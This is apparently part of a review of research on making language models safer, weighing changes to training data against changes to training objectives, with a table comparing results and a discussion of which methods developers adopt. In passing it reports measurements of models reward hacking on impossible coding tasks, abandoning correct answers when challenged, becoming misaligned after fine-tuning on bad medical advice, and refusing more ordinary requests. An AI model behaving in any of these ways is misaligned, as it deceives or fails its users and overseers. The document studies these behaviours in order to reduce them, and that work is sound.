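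In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI systems in the training data. Adding synthetic documents in which AI behaves well lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them. The objective was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that data can have a lasting effect of its own.

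### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The most extensive test of this kind on a commercial developer's models changed both the data and the reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote synthetic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk, in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real, and a response scores well if it clearly retracts the citation.

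The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same compute, on only the usual data. The new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users.

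A model given only the health conversations in this training also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but scored its responses for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model scored on the beneficial-trait criteria improved on seven. The benefit therefore came from changing what the reward measured rather than from the new prompts alone. Changing the reward in this way changes the objective, even though the reinforcement-learning method was the same.

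The trait-trained model was also harder to push into bad behaviour. When a prompt told it to give poor medical guidance, its average score on health evaluations fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the model trained on the usual data. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had no reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the extra resistance to fine-tuning could therefore come from extensive reinforcement learning of any kind.

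The model refused more often, with refusals in everyday conversations rising from 1.5% to 2.7%. The extra refusals do not explain most of the gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused. They found no loss of capability, and the model's score on a software engineering test rose by seven points, which is surprising for a change to 5% of the data. Error bars calculated from test samples do not cover chance differences between training runs, so repeated runs would make all of these results more convincing.

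### Comparing the effects

In a few cases, researchers have measured the effects of both kinds of change on the same test. The third row uses Blank and colleagues' experiments on how often OLMo 3 abandons correct answers.

| Measure | Change of objective | Change of data |
|---|---|---|
| Copied faces, starting from 300 images | Ambient Diffusion: 47.9% to 29.9% | Ten times as many images: 47.9% to 0.5% |
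| Calibration error on other tasks, after training on mathematics | RLCR's reward: 0.49 to 0.25 | 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty added before RLCR: 0.25 to 0.18 |
| Correct answers abandoned under challenge | SFT instead of DPO: 31.6% to 21.3% | GPT-judged pairs instead of Qwen pairs: 38.1% to 21.1% |
| Evaluations significantly improved, out of ten | Beneficial-trait conversations and reward: seven | The same conversations with a helpfulness reward: none |

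The objective had the larger effect in the second and fourth rows, and the data did in the other two. The changes differ in size, so this even split doesn't show that the objective and the data matter equally. Collecting ten times as many images may be impossible, while writing 500 examples is easy. Those examples also reduced accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The rows suggest that more varied data works best when a model copies because it has too few examples, and that a different reward works best when the existing one favours the wrong behaviour. Adding prompts doesn't fix the second problem because the reward still favours the same behaviour.

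Most of the other results cannot be compared directly. Tice and colleagues reported a 36-point fall in misalignment, compared with a 9.1-point average gain at OpenAI, but this is not evidence that their method is four times as strong, because the tests, models and stages of training were different.

### What developers report using

A safer objective is underused if developers mostly leave it out even though they could adopt it at a reasonable cost and have no cheaper way to get the same benefit. Usually only a model's developers know whether they left it out, because most developers who release a model's weights do not publish the full training recipe, and companies that sell access to their models disclose even less.

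The goldfish loss has the clearest record of adoption. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) reports that both new Apertus models keep it with the same settings and extend it to image and audio tokens. Apertus comes from public institutions that made respect for copyright a design goal. Outsiders have even less evidence about the adoption of confidence rewards, because recent model reports leave out calibration figures. The beneficial-trait study shows that OpenAI has tested a safety-focused reward in a realistic training mixture, but it describes the results as support for a research direction.

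Developers have good reason to be cautious about changing pretraining. A full run is too expensive to repeat, and small tests can mislead. Xu and colleagues had to restart training of their smaller model partly because a learning rate that worked well in small experiments did not suit the full run. If a setting as familiar as the learning rate can fail this way, a new loss could too. Most evidence for RLCR comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and *Safety Pretraining* used even smaller models.

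Some safer objectives are not ready to adopt. Nobody has reported training a model with the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, and Scientist AI still lacks empirical tests. The methods for preserving variety, including forward KL penalties, have produced mixed or modest gains in small language models. Developers may also prefer a method that leaves the objective unchanged, such as inoculation prompting.

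These reasons apply least to the goldfish loss. Skipping 2% of tokens requires only about 2% more text for the same number of predictions, and the loss has worked in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Apertus developers did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss, so the effect on capability at that size is unknown, but smaller matched comparisons showed almost no effect. Refusals and output filters are easier to add to a finished model, but they leave the memorized text in place. The goldfish loss is the strongest candidate for an underused safety measure for developers who release their weights and so cannot control how others use the model.
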